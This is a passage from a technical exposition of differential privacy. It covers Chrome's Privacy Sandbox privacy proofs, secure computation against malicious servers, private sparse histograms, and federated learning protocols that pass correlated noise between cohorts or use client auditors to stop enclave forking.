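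Pr[answers from M to A ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[answers from M⁻ˣ to A ∈ W] + δ,

and the same holds with M and M⁻ˣ swapped. In the hidden-bit game described earlier, the adversary writes both versions of the data. Here it writes one, and the model produces the other by removing x.

In this model, removing x only reassigns any purchases that belonged to it to a dummy ad. The ad display and the purchases stay in the database, so the two versions differ only in the links between ads and purchases.

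For a single round, this matches ordinary differential privacy. Over several rounds, it is strictly stronger than the definition for a fixed database, which covers only adversaries that submit the same database every time. Suppose a mechanism publishes a noisy sales total on the first day and the exact change from the previous day on each later day. If the database never changes, the later answers are zero and reveal nothing, but if the adversary can add Ana's purchase on the second day, the mechanism publishes the exact amount she spent.

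### A budget for every report

The proof combines Chrome's limit on each ad with a limit that the aggregation service places on each report. For each report, the service records the total ε of the requests that have used it, and rejects any request that would take the total above a maximum, ε_max.

In one request, removing x changes the totals by at most the combined value of x's reports in that batch. The noise has scale 65,536/ε, so the privacy loss for x is at most

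ε · (value of x's reports in the batch) / 65,536.

Suppose Ana's ad has led to two purchases. The first uses half of the ad's value limit and the second uses a quarter. With ε_max = 1 and repeated use of reports allowed, the company might make these requests:

| Request | ε | Ana's reports in the batch | Share of the value limit | Privacy loss for the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 0.6 | Both | 3/4 | 0.45 |
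| Sneakers | 0.4 | First | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| Sandals | 0.4 | Second | 1/4 | 0.10 |

The requests have a combined ε of 1.4, but each report has used an ε of exactly 1. The ad's total loss is 0.75 because its two reports together use three-quarters of its value limit.

The same calculation works for any series of requests. If report y has value v_y, then adding up the losses report by report instead of request by request gives

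total loss for x ≤ Σ (v_y / 65,536) · (total ε spent on y) ≤ ε_max · Σ v_y / 65,536 ≤ ε_max,

where the sums run over x's reports. The second inequality uses the service's limit and the third uses Chrome's. Neither would be enough alone. Without Chrome's limit, one ad could produce any number of reports, each with its own budget. Without the service's limit, the company could aggregate one report again and again until the noise averaged out.

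The service's refusal of a request reveals nothing about x, because it depends only on report IDs and earlier requests, which are the same with and without x. The service can therefore refuse openly, unlike Feldman and Zrnic's individual filter.

This bounds the losses along any fixed sequence of databases and queries. To extend it to an adaptive adversary, Ghazi and colleagues fix the answers up to some round. Those answers determine the adversary's next database and query, as well as the mechanism's stored state, because the mechanism doesn't keep any of the noise it has used. The next answer therefore comes from an ordinary one-shot mechanism chosen based on earlier outputs.

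The proof then treats x as the entire dataset, which is either present or absent, and makes everyone else's data part of the query. A price cut that brings in a thousand new buyers therefore changes the next query but not the dataset. Privacy filters apply in this setting, and Rogers and colleagues had already proved that adding up adaptively chosen values of ε and δ gives a valid filter. The filter is never triggered, because the two limits keep x's total within the budget on every path.

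### Totals for keys that nobody listed

The δ in the guarantee comes from another proposed feature, key discovery. A campaign might have millions of possible keys, which are combinations of region, device and product, and the company may not know which led to any sales. With key discovery, the service finds the keys in the reports.

Publishing a key can reveal that someone's report contained it, even if the total is noisy. The service would therefore limit the noise to the range from −τ to τ and publish only totals above τ, where

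τ = 65,536 · (1 + ln(Λ₀/δ)/ε)

and Λ₀ is the maximum number of reports for each ad. If Ana's report is the only one with a certain key, the service would publish that key with probability at most δ/Λ₀, so all of her ad's reports together add at most δ.

With ε = 64, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a limit of ten reports, τ is about 82,000. A company that records sales in cents would see a key only if its noisy total exceeded about $820. At ε = 1, the threshold would be about $11,200.

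### Reports on single ads

Attribution Reporting could also send companies noisy reports about individual ad displays, which they use to train models that predict sales. These event-level reports don't pass through the aggregation service, so Chrome adds the randomness itself.

It uses a form of randomized response. Suppose Chrome may send up to three reports about sneakers and sandals, at the end of certain days. In one example from Ghazi and colleagues, this allows 27 possible patterns of reports. When the ad first appears, Chrome decides at random whether to report truthfully. If not, it picks one of the 27 patterns at random and follows it, whatever Ana buys. The probability of choosing truthful reporting is

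(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 26).

At ε = 3, the true pattern has a probability of about 44% and each of the others about 2%, a ratio of e³, or about 20.

The shop might see an early report and change its prices before the next one, which could change what Ana buys. This does not weaken the guarantee, because Chrome made its random choice before any purchases, and every pattern has a probability between 1/(e^ε + 26) and e^ε/(e^ε + 26) no matter how the reports affect her purchases. Event-level reports therefore satisfy pure differential privacy.

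### Counting the people who saw a campaign

Private Aggregation has no ad displays to attach a budget to, so it gives each device a new budget every ten minutes. The company's code can also store information in the browser and use it across websites, but only to produce encrypted reports.

To count the people who saw each of four campaigns, the code might report a value the first time a device shows an ad from each campaign. If each report uses half of the value limit, Chrome can count two campaigns in one ten-minute window, and a third ad in that window adds nothing. If Ana later sees another ad from the first campaign, the code finds a record of the earlier one in storage and reports zero.

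The proof is almost the same as for Attribution Reporting, but the privacy unit is one device in one ten-minute window. The proof is hard to extend to everything a device does, because removing one window can change the reports from other windows. Without the window in which Ana first saw the shoe ad, the browser has no record of that display and counts a later one as her first.

Ghazi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for longer periods. It compares two runs that hide the stored data after different cut-off times. Each window between the two cut-offs adds ε, so the total for an hour at ε = 64 is 384.

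### What the guarantee leaves exposed

The maximum ε for each report was 64, and e^64 is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the formal guarantee permits almost complete disclosure. Suppose a company requests the total for a single report whose value is either 0 or the full 65,536. It can guess the value by checking whether the answer is above 32,768. The noise would make that guess wrong less than once in 100 trillion attempts.

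An ordinary purchase can have better protection than this worst case. If Ana's $70 purchase is the only one linked to the ad and the company records it in dollars, the ad's privacy loss is at most 64 × 70/65,536, or about 0.07. If the company records it in cents, the bound rises to about 6.8. Since the company chooses the units, Chrome can guarantee Ana only that the loss is at most 64.

That promise also applies separately to each ad display. If Ana sees ten ads, the bound on what the totals reveal about all ten together is ten times as large.

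The guarantee covers only information that links activity on different websites. If Ana has an account with the blog, the blog may know which ads she saw, and if she logged in to the shop, the shop knows what she bought. Differential privacy limits only what the reports add about the connection between those ads and her purchases.

The theorem also differs from the software in assuming that Chrome sends an empty report for every unmatched purchase, so it excludes the settings described earlier under which Chrome sent nothing. It gives each report a separate budget, whereas the real service kept one budget for all reports from the same website with the same reporting time and software version. This second difference does not weaken the bound, because a shared budget runs out at least as early as a separate one would.

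### Cookie Monster's different assumption

In *Cookie Monster*, Tholoniat, Sodhi and colleagues (2024) had already used individual privacy accounting for advertising reports. Their system keeps the privacy budgets on each person's device. They built it into Chrome and found that it allowed many more measurements than systems based on the traditional definition of differential privacy, under comparable privacy protection. The work came out of a community group at the W3C, the organization that develops web standards.

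Ghazi and colleagues took individual accounting from Cookie Monster, but they make a different assumption about what the adversary knows. By their account, Cookie Monster assumes that the adversary knows only the ad displays or only the purchases. A privacy proof can then compare a run in which Ana saw the ad with one in which she did not. In Chrome's interfaces, the advertising company has code on both websites and would notice if an ad display disappeared. The proof for Attribution Reporting therefore keeps every display and purchase in place and hides only the links between them.

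### Retirement and replacement

Google announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire both interfaces. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) attributed the decision to low adoption and industry feedback about the technologies' expected value. On its status page, Google (2025) also listed the aggregation service for removal.

Google had already decided to keep its existing approach to third-party cookies. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a notice to Chrome's developers, expected use of Attribution Reporting to fall because companies could still measure ads with cookies. Turner (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, made the same argument for Private Aggregation. Both later posted new usage figures:

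| Share of Chrome page loads | February 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution Reporting | 22.1% | About 20% | 19.7% |
| Private Aggregation | 3.5% | About 3% | 2.4% |

These shares seem high for technologies with low adoption. Lin explains that a few advertising companies accounted for most of the use, because their code ran on very many websites. In November 2025, the Chrome developers who reviewed the plan for Attribution Reporting approved deprecating it, but withheld approval for removing it until they could see whether usage had fallen.

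According to both notices, the aggregation service would stop computing the noisy totals by late December 2025, before the browser code was due to be removed. Google's *Chrome 152* (2026), the release notes for the version of 25 August, listed Private Aggregation as removed. Two weeks later, Google's *Chrome 153* (2026) listed Attribution Reporting under removals but still described its removal as planned.

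Google is now working with other browser makers on a shared standard. *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025), a December 2025 notice from Chrome's feature tracker, describes a new Attribution interface that draws on Attribution Reporting and on earlier designs from Meta, Mozilla and Apple's browser engine, WebKit. The notice gives no release date.

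## Secure computation when a server may cheat

Chrome's aggregation service could decrypt every report, so its users had to trust the enclave that ran it. Secure computation instead lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Some of these parties may be malicious and send false messages, leave out noise they should have added, stop early, or pool what they see.

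### Protecting each party from all the others

Suppose ten hospitals each hold their own patients' records and exchange messages to estimate the total number of flu cases. Vadhan and Wang point out that a protocol with m parties is differentially private against every malicious coalition of m − 1 parties exactly when each party's strategy is an interactive differentially private mechanism. Each hospital's strategy is a mechanism whose dataset is that hospital's records. The two conditions are equivalent because the other nine hospitals, if they collude, act as a single adversary, and interactive differential privacy must hold against every adversary.

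In the extreme case, called the local model, every person is a separate party and trusts nobody else. This makes totals much noisier. If 10,000 people each add Laplace noise of scale 1 to a single bit, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 141. A trusted curator could provide the same ε of 1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Cryptography can close most of this gap if we also assume that some of the other parties do not join the coalition and that the adversary cannot break the encryption.

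### A count with two servers

In a simple protocol, two servers count the people who have flu, and at most one server is malicious. Each client splits a private bit x into two shares. It picks a random number r between 0 and 999,999, sends r to the first server, and sends x − r to the second, with all arithmetic modulo one million. If Ana's bit is 1, her shares might be 381,204 and 618,797. Each share on its own is uniformly random and reveals nothing about her.

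Each server sums its shares, adds whole-number Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and publishes the result. The two published numbers add up to the true count plus both servers' noise. One server's noise is enough for privacy, so the privacy guarantee still holds if the other server adds none. When both servers are honest, the total noise has twice the variance needed for privacy.

A proof by simulation compares the protocol with an imaginary one run by a trusted party:

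1. **Write an ideal functionality.** A trusted party receives everyone's bits and gives the adversary the count plus the honest server's noise. It also lets the adversary change the final result, since a malicious server can publish any number.
2. **Prove that its output is private.** One person changes the count by at most 1, so the noisy count has pure ε-differential privacy.
3. **Build a simulator for any real adversary.** Suppose the first server is malicious. The simulator sends it a random number in place of each honest client's share. It then gets the noisy count from the trusted party, subtracts the total of those random numbers, and presents the result as the second server's published number.
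4. **Conclude that the real view is private.** The malicious server sees exactly the same distribution of messages in both cases. The simulator produced them from the noisy count alone, so the real view is as private as the noisy count.

Malicious clients can send shares that add up to 5,000 instead of 0 or 1. This ruins the count but does not reduce the noise that protects Ana, because it only adds a number the adversary already knows.

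The functionality has to include everything the adversary can do in the real protocol. Suppose a malicious server can claim that every client except Ana has dropped out. The second server would then publish Ana's bit plus noise, which differential privacy allows. Without the noise, it would reveal her bit exactly, even if the cryptography worked. If the malicious server could also make the second server repeat the count with fresh noise, each repetition would use another ε, and the functionality would have to include those repetitions too.

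In a protocol with many rounds, the functionality is an interactive mechanism. The simulator sits between it and the adversary and starts without any data, so the theorem on interactive post-processing applies. However, step 2 requires a proof of privacy against an adaptive adversary, because malicious parties can choose their later inputs after seeing earlier outputs.

### When the guarantee becomes computational

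The simulation above is exact, so the original ε carries over unchanged. Some simulations are only approximate. If the real and simulated views give every event the same probability to within η, the real protocol keeps the same ε, but δ rises to

δ + (1 + e^ε)η.

One η comes from replacing the real view on x with the simulated one, and the other, multiplied by e^ε, comes from replacing the simulated view on x′ with the real one. With ε = 1 and η = 2⁻⁴⁰, the increase is about 3 × 10⁻¹².

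The two-server example also assumed that nobody could intercept the shares. In practice, clients encrypt them, and an eavesdropper sees the encrypted messages. A simulator without Ana's data can only send encryptions of other values, such as zeros. An adversary with unlimited computing power could work out the keys, decrypt both of Ana's shares and add them. For that adversary η is close to 1, so the protocol does not satisfy the ordinary definition of differential privacy.

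Mironov, Pandey, Reingold and Vadhan defined a weaker guarantee for such protocols in *Computational Differential Privacy* (2009). It considers only efficient adversaries, whose running time is at most a polynomial in a security parameter κ, such as the length of a key. A mechanism M satisfies the definition if, for every efficient algorithm A and every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′,

Pr[A(M(x)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(M(x′)) = 1] + negl(κ),

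where negl(κ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in κ. Unlike the ordinary definition, this one covers only the sets of outputs that an efficient algorithm can recognize.

They also gave a stronger version based on simulation. It requires that there be a mechanism that is differentially private in the ordinary sense and whose output no efficient algorithm can tell apart from M's. Simulation proofs fit this version well because the ideal functionality and the simulator together form such a mechanism.

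Computational guarantees can expire. Someone who records the encrypted messages today may be able to read them in 20 years.

They also make composition harder. The earlier proofs for alternating conversations do not apply directly, because their adversaries and simulators may need unlimited computing power. A designer can instead replace each cryptographic protocol with its ideal functionality and then apply the composition theorems to the functionalities. This works only if each protocol stays secure when it runs alongside the others. Standard simulation definitions consider one run at a time, and security can fail when several run at once, as with the zero-knowledge proofs that worried Vadhan and Wang.

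### Sparse histograms

Suppose a browser company wants to know which web addresses cause crashes. If each address is a 32-byte string, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible addresses, so the servers cannot keep a counter for each one. Almost all the counts would be zero, which makes this a sparse histogram.

*Distributed, Private, Sparse Histograms in the Two-Server Model* (2022) gave a protocol for two semi-honest servers whose resource use does not depend on the number of possible values. Braun, Gascón and colleagues extended this to malicious servers in *Malicious Security for Sparse Private Histograms* (2024). Each client contributes a value at one index, such as a 1 at the index for the address that crashed. The adversary may control one server and any number of clients, but the two servers must not collude.

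The error is at most proportional to log(1/δ)/ε, however many addresses are possible. This is the best achievable rate and matches what a trusted curator could do. The log(1/δ) factor comes from publishing only addresses whose noisy counts exceed a threshold, a standard method that Chrome's proposed key discovery feature also uses. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, log(1/δ)/ε is about 14, so an address with hundreds of reports would stand out in the result, while one with three would probably be missing.

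The servers may also learn something while they compute the histogram. Suppose matching identical addresses shows one server how many different addresses there are. If Ana is the only person who reported a certain address, this number is one higher with her data than without it. Revealing the exact number to the server would break differential privacy, even if every published count were noisy.

The ideal functionality must therefore include this leakage, and step 2 of the proof must cover it together with the output. For example, the functionality might give the adversary a noisy count of different addresses with ε = 0.2 and a noisy histogram with ε = 0.8, for a total ε of 1. The bound must also hold whatever the malicious clients submit. They might all report an address that they suspect Ana visited, to see whether her report changes the count. Braun and colleagues formalize a way to prove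 malicious security when the output and any such leakage must be differentially private.

Communication and computation both grow in proportion to the number of clients. Braun and colleagues calculate that with a billion clients, each server would need less than 26 KiB of communication per client, or up to about 27 terabytes in total.

*PLASMA* (Mouris, Sarkar and Tsoutsos, 2024) uses three servers to find the most common strings. It protects both the correctness of the result and the privacy of honest clients when a malicious server colludes with malicious clients. *Paras* (Mouris, Piske and colleagues, 2026) uses two servers and also tolerates one of them colluding with any number of malicious clients.

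The threshold method does not satisfy pure differential privacy because it has a small chance of revealing an address that only one person reported. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) instead uses a "private item blanket", which pads the list of indices to a target length and hides whether any one person's index was among them. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of records, while the best previous method with a fixed running time needed roughly the square of that number. It also leads to the first secure protocol for purely private histograms that combines the best achievable error with nearly linear complexity.

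### Passing correlated noise between cohorts

The earlier section on federated learning assumed an honest server that kept the raw updates and the noise secret. According to *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024), Google's keyboard training added up users' updates securely. The published models were differentially private, but what Google saw was not.

When the noise is independent, clients can protect themselves from the server. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021), each client adds a small amount of noise to its update, and a cryptographic protocol lets the server see only the sum. The total noise in the sum is large enough to protect every client, although each client's own noise would be too small to protect it alone.

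Correlated noise is harder because each round has to cancel some noise from earlier rounds. The clients who generated that noise may be offline, and the server must not have access to it, since it could then subtract the noise and recover the updates. Two papers from October 2024 solve this by letting each cohort of clients pass secret information to the next.

### An encrypted store with a shared key

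Ball and colleagues let the server store the data in encrypted form, under a key that no single party knows. Each client j in the current cohort holds a share sⱼ, and the key s is the sum of the shares. The encryption of a message x is

c = As + Te + x,

where A is a public random matrix, T is a public whole number larger than any entry of x, and e is a small random error. All arithmetic is modulo a large number. The learning-with-errors assumption says that c looks random to any efficient adversary without the key. The protocol uses a more efficient variant based on polynomials.

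Someone who knows s can subtract As and take the remainder after dividing by T. For a single entry with T = 1,000, e = 3 and x = 42, subtracting As leaves 3,042, and the remainder is 42.

Because the formula is linear, the clients can encrypt a sum without assembling the key. Each client uploads Asⱼ + Teⱼ + xⱼ, and the server adds the uploads to get an encryption of the sum of the xⱼ. The server can also combine stored encryptions using fixed weights. To reveal a combination, each client sends its part of the term that contains the key, and the server subtracts the sum of these parts from the combined encryption.

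The clients also add fresh errors to these parts. Without the fresh errors, the server in the example would learn that e was 3, and collecting such errors would let it solve for the key. If the fresh errors add up to 5, the server gets 8,042 instead, which still has a remainder of 42.

For training with correlated noise, the cohorts store their updates and reveal them only combined with new noise. In the earlier two-round example, the server learns g₁ + z₁ and then ½g₁ + g₂ + z₂, which are the rows of CG + Z. The matrix mechanism's analysis already covers the privacy of CG + Z, so it can serve as step 2 of the simulation proof.

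At the end of a round, each client splits its key share into d random pieces that sum to it and sends them to d random clients in the next cohort. Each new client adds up the pieces it receives to get its own share, so the new shares still sum to s. The key stays hidden as long as every honest client sends a piece to an honest client and receives one from an honest client. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds with 1,000 clients each, and the adversary controls a third of every cohort. By the paper's bound, d = 53 keeps the chance that this condition fails at any point in the run below one in a billion.

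When a client drops out, its key share is lost, so Ball and colleagues give each client a group of "chaperones" in later cohorts who can help the server rebuild the share. But if a client drops out after uploading its encrypted update, the server could use the rebuilt share to decrypt that update. Each client therefore also covers its upload with a random-looking mask. The chaperones help remove the mask if the client finishes the round, or rebuild the key share if it doesn't, but they must never do both for the same client. Ball and colleagues assume that everyone can see which messages arrived, so the server can't tell some chaperones that a client finished and others that it dropped out.

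The theorem covers a semi-honest adversary that controls the server and at most a fraction γ of each cohort. The formal proof covers the version without dropouts. In it, the simulator replaces honest clients' encrypted uploads with random numbers and chooses their later messages so that the server decrypts the result supplied by the ideal functionality.

Ball and colleagues suspect that the protocol is also secure against malicious parties, given a reliable directory of clients' keys and a trustworthy way to choose each cohort. They didn't prove this formally because both would be "very big assumptions" if the server is malicious.

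The extra communication is modest. With 1,000 clients per cohort, 1,000 rounds and updates of ten million 16-bit numbers, each client uploads about 35 MB per aggregation, which is 1.74 times the size of the unencrypted update. Messages between clients add little to this.

### Sharing the noise itself

Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2024), in *DMM*, divide the noise into shares using Shamir's 1979 method. To share the number 7 so that any two of three clients can recover it, we choose a random line that has height 7 at t = 0, such as 7 + 5t, and give the clients its heights at t = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two clients can work out the line from their points, and therefore the secret. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, and reveals nothing about it if the arithmetic is done modulo a prime. Higher-degree polynomials work the same way when more clients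 must be needed to recover the secret.

Clients can add their shares of two secrets to get shares of the sum. A cohort can therefore combine new updates with new and old noise and reveal only the result to the server.

The simplest way to pass a secret to the next cohort is for each client to divide its share among all the new clients. In a cohort of 64, this takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per secret. Bienstock and colleagues instead pack many secrets into one polynomial and pass them on in batches. In their tests, this takes about nine numbers per secret, and the figure does not grow with cohort size.

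They calculated how much data each client would send in a round when training a word-prediction model with about four million parameters. The figures for the most accurate noise pattern are for the most expensive round:

| | Most accurate noise pattern | Tree-based pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Simple resharing | 2.13 TB | 11.4 GB |
| Packed resharing | 4.68 GB | 25.1 MB |

Ordinary secure aggregation with independent noise takes 16.2 MB. In training runs with 40 clients per round, the new method was five to six percentage points more accurate than the earlier method with independent noise, and about as accurate as training with a trusted server. The tree-based pattern was only slightly less accurate than the best one, so its much lower overhead probably makes it the better choice.

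This protocol is proven secure against malicious adversaries. The proof requires that corrupted clients and honest clients who drop out total fewer than (1/2 − μ)n in each cohort of n, where μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2. The overhead calculations use μ = 1/6, which allows at most 21 such clients in a cohort of 64.

Under this limit, the honest clients' shares determine every shared secret. The simulator plays the honest clients, so it can compute what a malicious client should send next. If the client sends something else, the simulator calculates the resulting error, χ, and sends it to the ideal functionality, which adds it to the output. The error does not depend on honest clients' updates or noise, so the adversary could have added it after the output appeared. The attack may therefore spoil the model, but it doesn't weaken privacy.

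Shamir's method needs no computational assumption. But the clients exchange encrypted shares through the server, and Bienstock and colleagues state that the final guarantee is computational differential privacy.

### Noise from honest clients

Neither protocol can rely on corrupted clients to add noise. Ball and colleagues compensate in advance by multiplying the noise variance by 1/(1 − γ), which is 1.5 if up to a third of each cohort may be corrupt. The main privacy theorem of Bienstock and colleagues assumes that all n clients add noise. They acknowledge in an appendix that the guarantee weakens if some clients are corrupt or drop out. If a third of the clients are corrupt or drop out, the remaining noise has two-thirds of the planned variance, so a designer should increase the variance beforehand.

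The proofs also need to cover updates that depend on earlier models. Ball and colleagues write their simulation for inputs fixed in advance and say it is easy to extend. The privacy theorem of Bienstock and colleagues also compares two fixed sequences of updates. Denisov and colleagues' argument for adaptive updates does not apply directly, because it requires noise spread equally in all directions and these protocols use whole-number noise.

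The Rényi filter described earlier can fill this gap if each row of CG depends only on current and past updates. Each row has its own fresh noise, so Ana's influence on a row limits the Rényi loss from that row. The squares of these influences add up to at most the squared sensitivity, even if the adversary chooses them adaptively. Apart from a small correction for whole-number noise, the bound on the total Rényi loss is the same as for fixed updates.

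### Who chooses the cohort

The two protocols make different assumptions about the members of a cohort:

| | Ball and colleagues | Bienstock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information passed between cohorts | Shares of an encryption key | Shares of past noise |
| Adversary in the theorem | Semi-honest | Malicious |
| Limit on corrupted clients | A fraction γ of each cohort | Fewer than (1/2 − μ)n, including honest dropouts |
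| Who chooses the cohort | The server | Anyone who respects the limit; in practice, the server |

Both theorems assume that the limit on corrupted clients holds. If the adversary controlled every client in one cohort, those clients could combine their shares to recover the key or the past noise, and the server could then work out earlier updates. Takagi and Hasegawa object that a malicious server could arrange this, because it selects the clients.

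## Federated learning with a malicious server and client auditors

Takagi and Hasegawa of LY Corporation designed a federated learning system that protects clients even when a malicious server selects the cohorts. Their adversary controls the server and up to a fraction γ of all clients. It can choose cohorts, restart rounds, run several rounds at once, and make its clients send anything. The limit γ applies to the whole population, so a cohort may consist entirely of clients the adversary controls.

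### How a repeated round reveals an update

Suppose each update is a single number, and the noise for a certain round, including the part that cancels earlier noise, is 3.1. The server runs this round twice from the same saved state:

| Run | Cohort | Sum of updates | Noise | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ana and corrupt clients who send 0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Second | Only corrupt clients, who send 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

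Subtracting the second total from the first gives 0.8, exactly Ana's update. Adding more noise would not help, because the noise cancels however large it is.

Drawing fresh noise for the second run doesn't solve the problem either. In the earlier two-round example, the server published g₁ + z₁ and then g₂ + z₂ − ½z₁, where each z has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose Ana joined only the first round. The server can repeat the second round 400 times with corrupt clients who send zeros, and with a new z₂ each time. The average of the results is −½z₁ with an error of about 0.05, so the server learns z₁ to within about 0.1. It can then remove most of the noise from the total that contains Ana's update.

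Ana can't detect either attack. Her phone took part once, as the participation schema allows, and the repeated rounds involved only clients that the server controls.

### Why an enclave alone does not prevent this

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, runs a program in isolation, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change the program's memory. The enclave can also produce a signed report containing a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor's manufacturer certifies the signing key. A phone checks the report before sending any data, in a process called remote attestation.

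Running the whole training program in an enclave is not enough. Training can take weeks, and an enclave loses its memory when it crashes. To be able to recover, it has to save its state outside the enclave by "sealing" it in an encrypted file that only the same program can open.

The server can't read or change this file, but it can copy it. It can start two enclaves from the same copy, which is a forking attack, or restart one from an older copy, which is a rollback attack. Every enclave is genuine and runs the correct code, so each passes attestation. No enclave can detect that the others exist or that its own saved state is out of date.

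The enclave could instead save nothing and begin a new training run after each crash. However, clients can't tell whether a crash is real, so the server could announce one and secretly continue the old run with corrupt clients. In the two-round example, Ana's privacy parameter μ for joining the first round is 1 if the run stops there and 1.118 if it continues. The privacy accounting has to assume that the old run continues and add the loss from the new run.

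Another option is to number the saved states using a separate security chip with a counter that only goes up. Takagi and Hasegawa point out that an enclave can't check whether the chip it is connected to is in the same computer. An attacker could connect it to a different chip elsewhere. Several enclaves could also keep copies of the state and agree on each change, but this requires more trusted code, and the state is lost if most of them crash together.

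### Integrity and linearizability

Takagi and Hasegawa treat the training state as one shared object that contains the number of completed rounds, the participation history and the noise. Each round reads this object, updates it and releases a noisy total. They reduce the privacy problem to two properties of these rounds.

Integrity means that every round follows its specification. Each round must use the current state, reject any cohort that breaks the participation schema, and add the noise intended for that round.

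Linearizability means that rounds, even if they overlap in time, give the same results as if they had run one after another in some order. If one round finished before another started, it must come first in that order.

For example, suppose six rounds are complete, and the server then runs one round with Ana's cohort and another with Ben's:

| What happens | Linearizable? |
|---|---|
| The rounds overlap. Ana's becomes round 7 and Ben's becomes round 8. | Yes |
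| The rounds overlap. Ben's becomes round 7 and Ana's becomes round 8. | Yes |
| The rounds overlap. Both become round 7. | No, because whichever ran second should have found round 7 already taken |
| Ana's round finishes before Ben's starts, but Ana's becomes round 8 and Ben's becomes round 7. | No, because Ana's round must come first |

The subtraction attack needs two versions of the same round, as in the third row. If training is linearizable, the server gets only one total for each round. Linearizable training also has only one participation history, so the earlier sensitivity calculation applies.

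With a malicious server, full linearizability would require all clients to agree on every round, which is impractical for millions of phones. Under a weaker property, fork-linearizability, the server can divide clients into groups that see different histories, as long as each group's history is consistent. Fork-linearizability is not enough because the server could put only corrupt clients in one group and use that group to repeat a round. The system is therefore designed to provide linearizability with a very small probability of failure.

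### How clients audit the server

The system uses clients' phones as the memory that enclaves lack. At the start of a training run, an enclave draws the random seeds for the noise and an ID for the run. Clients check the enclave's report and the list of all clients' keys, then store the ID. A trusted key directory must confirm that at most a fraction γ of the listed clients are corrupt.

The enclave seals the seeds and writes the first entry in a record of the training run. Each later entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. The latest entry also names the clients who will audit the next round. A round then works as follows:

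1. The server proposes a cohort, starts an enclave from the sealed file and gives it the record.
2. The enclave checks the record, reads the participation history from it, and rejects the cohort if it breaks the schema.
3. The enclave randomly draws the next round's auditors from a list of candidates supplied by the server. It keeps the result secret for now.
4. Through the server, it sends a signed report to the current auditors. The report contains a new random number and hashes of the cohort, the training settings and the record.
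5. Each honest auditor checks the report and the ID. If it has never signed for this version of the record, it signs the random number.
6. When the enclave has τ signatures, it adds an entry to the record that names the cohort and the next auditors.
7. The phones in the cohort check this entry and send encrypted updates. The enclave adds them up, adds the round's noise and releases the total.

An honest auditor signs only once for each version of the record. If all the auditors were honest and τ were more than half of them, two enclaves that started from the same version could not both collect enough signatures. An enclave that started from an old version would also fail, because that version's auditors would already have signed.

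Choosing auditors at random makes it unlikely that most of them are corrupt. The draw also has to stay secret until the current auditors sign, or the server could discard an unfavourable result and try again.

The server still has some influence through the list of candidates. The list must contain at least a fraction κ of all clients, where κ is the smallest share assumed to be available at any time. If κ is 50% and 10% of all clients are corrupt, the server can put every corrupt client on a list of half the population. Corrupt clients then make up 20% of the candidates, so the system needs more auditors.

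An enclave might crash after the auditors have signed but before it adds the new entry. Honest auditors would refuse to sign again, so training would stop. To avoid this, the enclave encrypts its choice of next auditors and includes the encrypted choice in the report that the current auditors sign. A replacement enclave can then use the existing signatures to add the same entry. The interrupted round produces no total, but the next round can begin.

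This recovery method relies on a secret key. If the key leaked, the server could see each draw early and keep causing crashes until it got the auditors it wanted. Takagi and Hasegawa also describe a method without a secret key. Auditors can sign a second time for a recovery step that releases no total, and they later choose which of the two possible histories to keep. But this requires two consecutive sets of auditors to be available, so the system is more likely to stall.

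### The privacy proof

The proof uses the simulation method described in the previous section. In the ideal functionality, a trusted party runs DP-FTRL. The adversary may choose the cohorts, each cohort's starting model, the corrupt clients' updates and the order in which rounds finish. It may not break the participation schema or use a round twice. With a small probability δ_privacy, the trusted party instead gives the adversary everyone's data, which represents a complete failure of the system.

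When there is no failure, Takagi and Hasegawa use the theorem of Denisov and colleagues on adaptive inputs to show that the functionality is (ε, δ)-differentially private. To include failures, let P(x) be the probability of some event on dataset x when there is no failure, let F(x) be its probability when there is one, and write p for δ_privacy. Then

(1 − p)P(x) + pF(x) ≤ (1 − p)(e^ε · P(x′) + δ) + p

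≤ e^ε · [(1 − p)P(x′) + pF(x′)] + δ + p.

The ideal functionality is therefore (ε, δ + δ_privacy)-differentially private.

The next step is to show that the real system has integrity and linearizability except with probability δ_privacy. When both properties hold, every total that the real adversary sees matches one from the trusted party. The simulator passes these totals on and replaces the honest clients' encrypted updates with random data. When either property fails, the simulator has everyone's data, so it can reproduce whatever the real adversary would see. The bound for the ideal functionality therefore also holds for the real system.

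The proof uses zero-out adjacency, so the guarantee does not hide that Ana took part, and the record lists the members of every cohort.

### Problems with the proof

The theorem that gives δ_privacy contains a misprint in the 2025 version of the paper. Let p now be the probability that a single round fails. The probability of at least one failure in R rounds is

1 − (1 − p)^R.

This expression is the probability that the system fails, as the appendix derives, but the theorem gives it as the probability that the system works. With p = 10⁻¹² and 10,000 rounds, it is about 10⁻⁸, so the theorem as printed would mean that the system almost always fails. The probability of success is (1 − p)^R.

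Takagi and Hasegawa also claim more than their proof supports. They state the conclusion as ordinary interactive differential privacy, but their simulation works only against efficient adversaries, so it gives computational differential privacy. The threat model already assumes that nobody can break the cryptography, so the theorem should be restated, but the system's design doesn't need to change.

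A third problem affects the numbers. The proof requires the signatures for an enclave to include a majority of the honest auditors. Suppose a of the n auditors are corrupt. If they all sign, an enclave needs only τ − a honest signatures, which leaves n − τ honest auditors who have not signed. The paper counts a failure if τ − a is less than n − τ, or equivalently if

a > 2τ − n.

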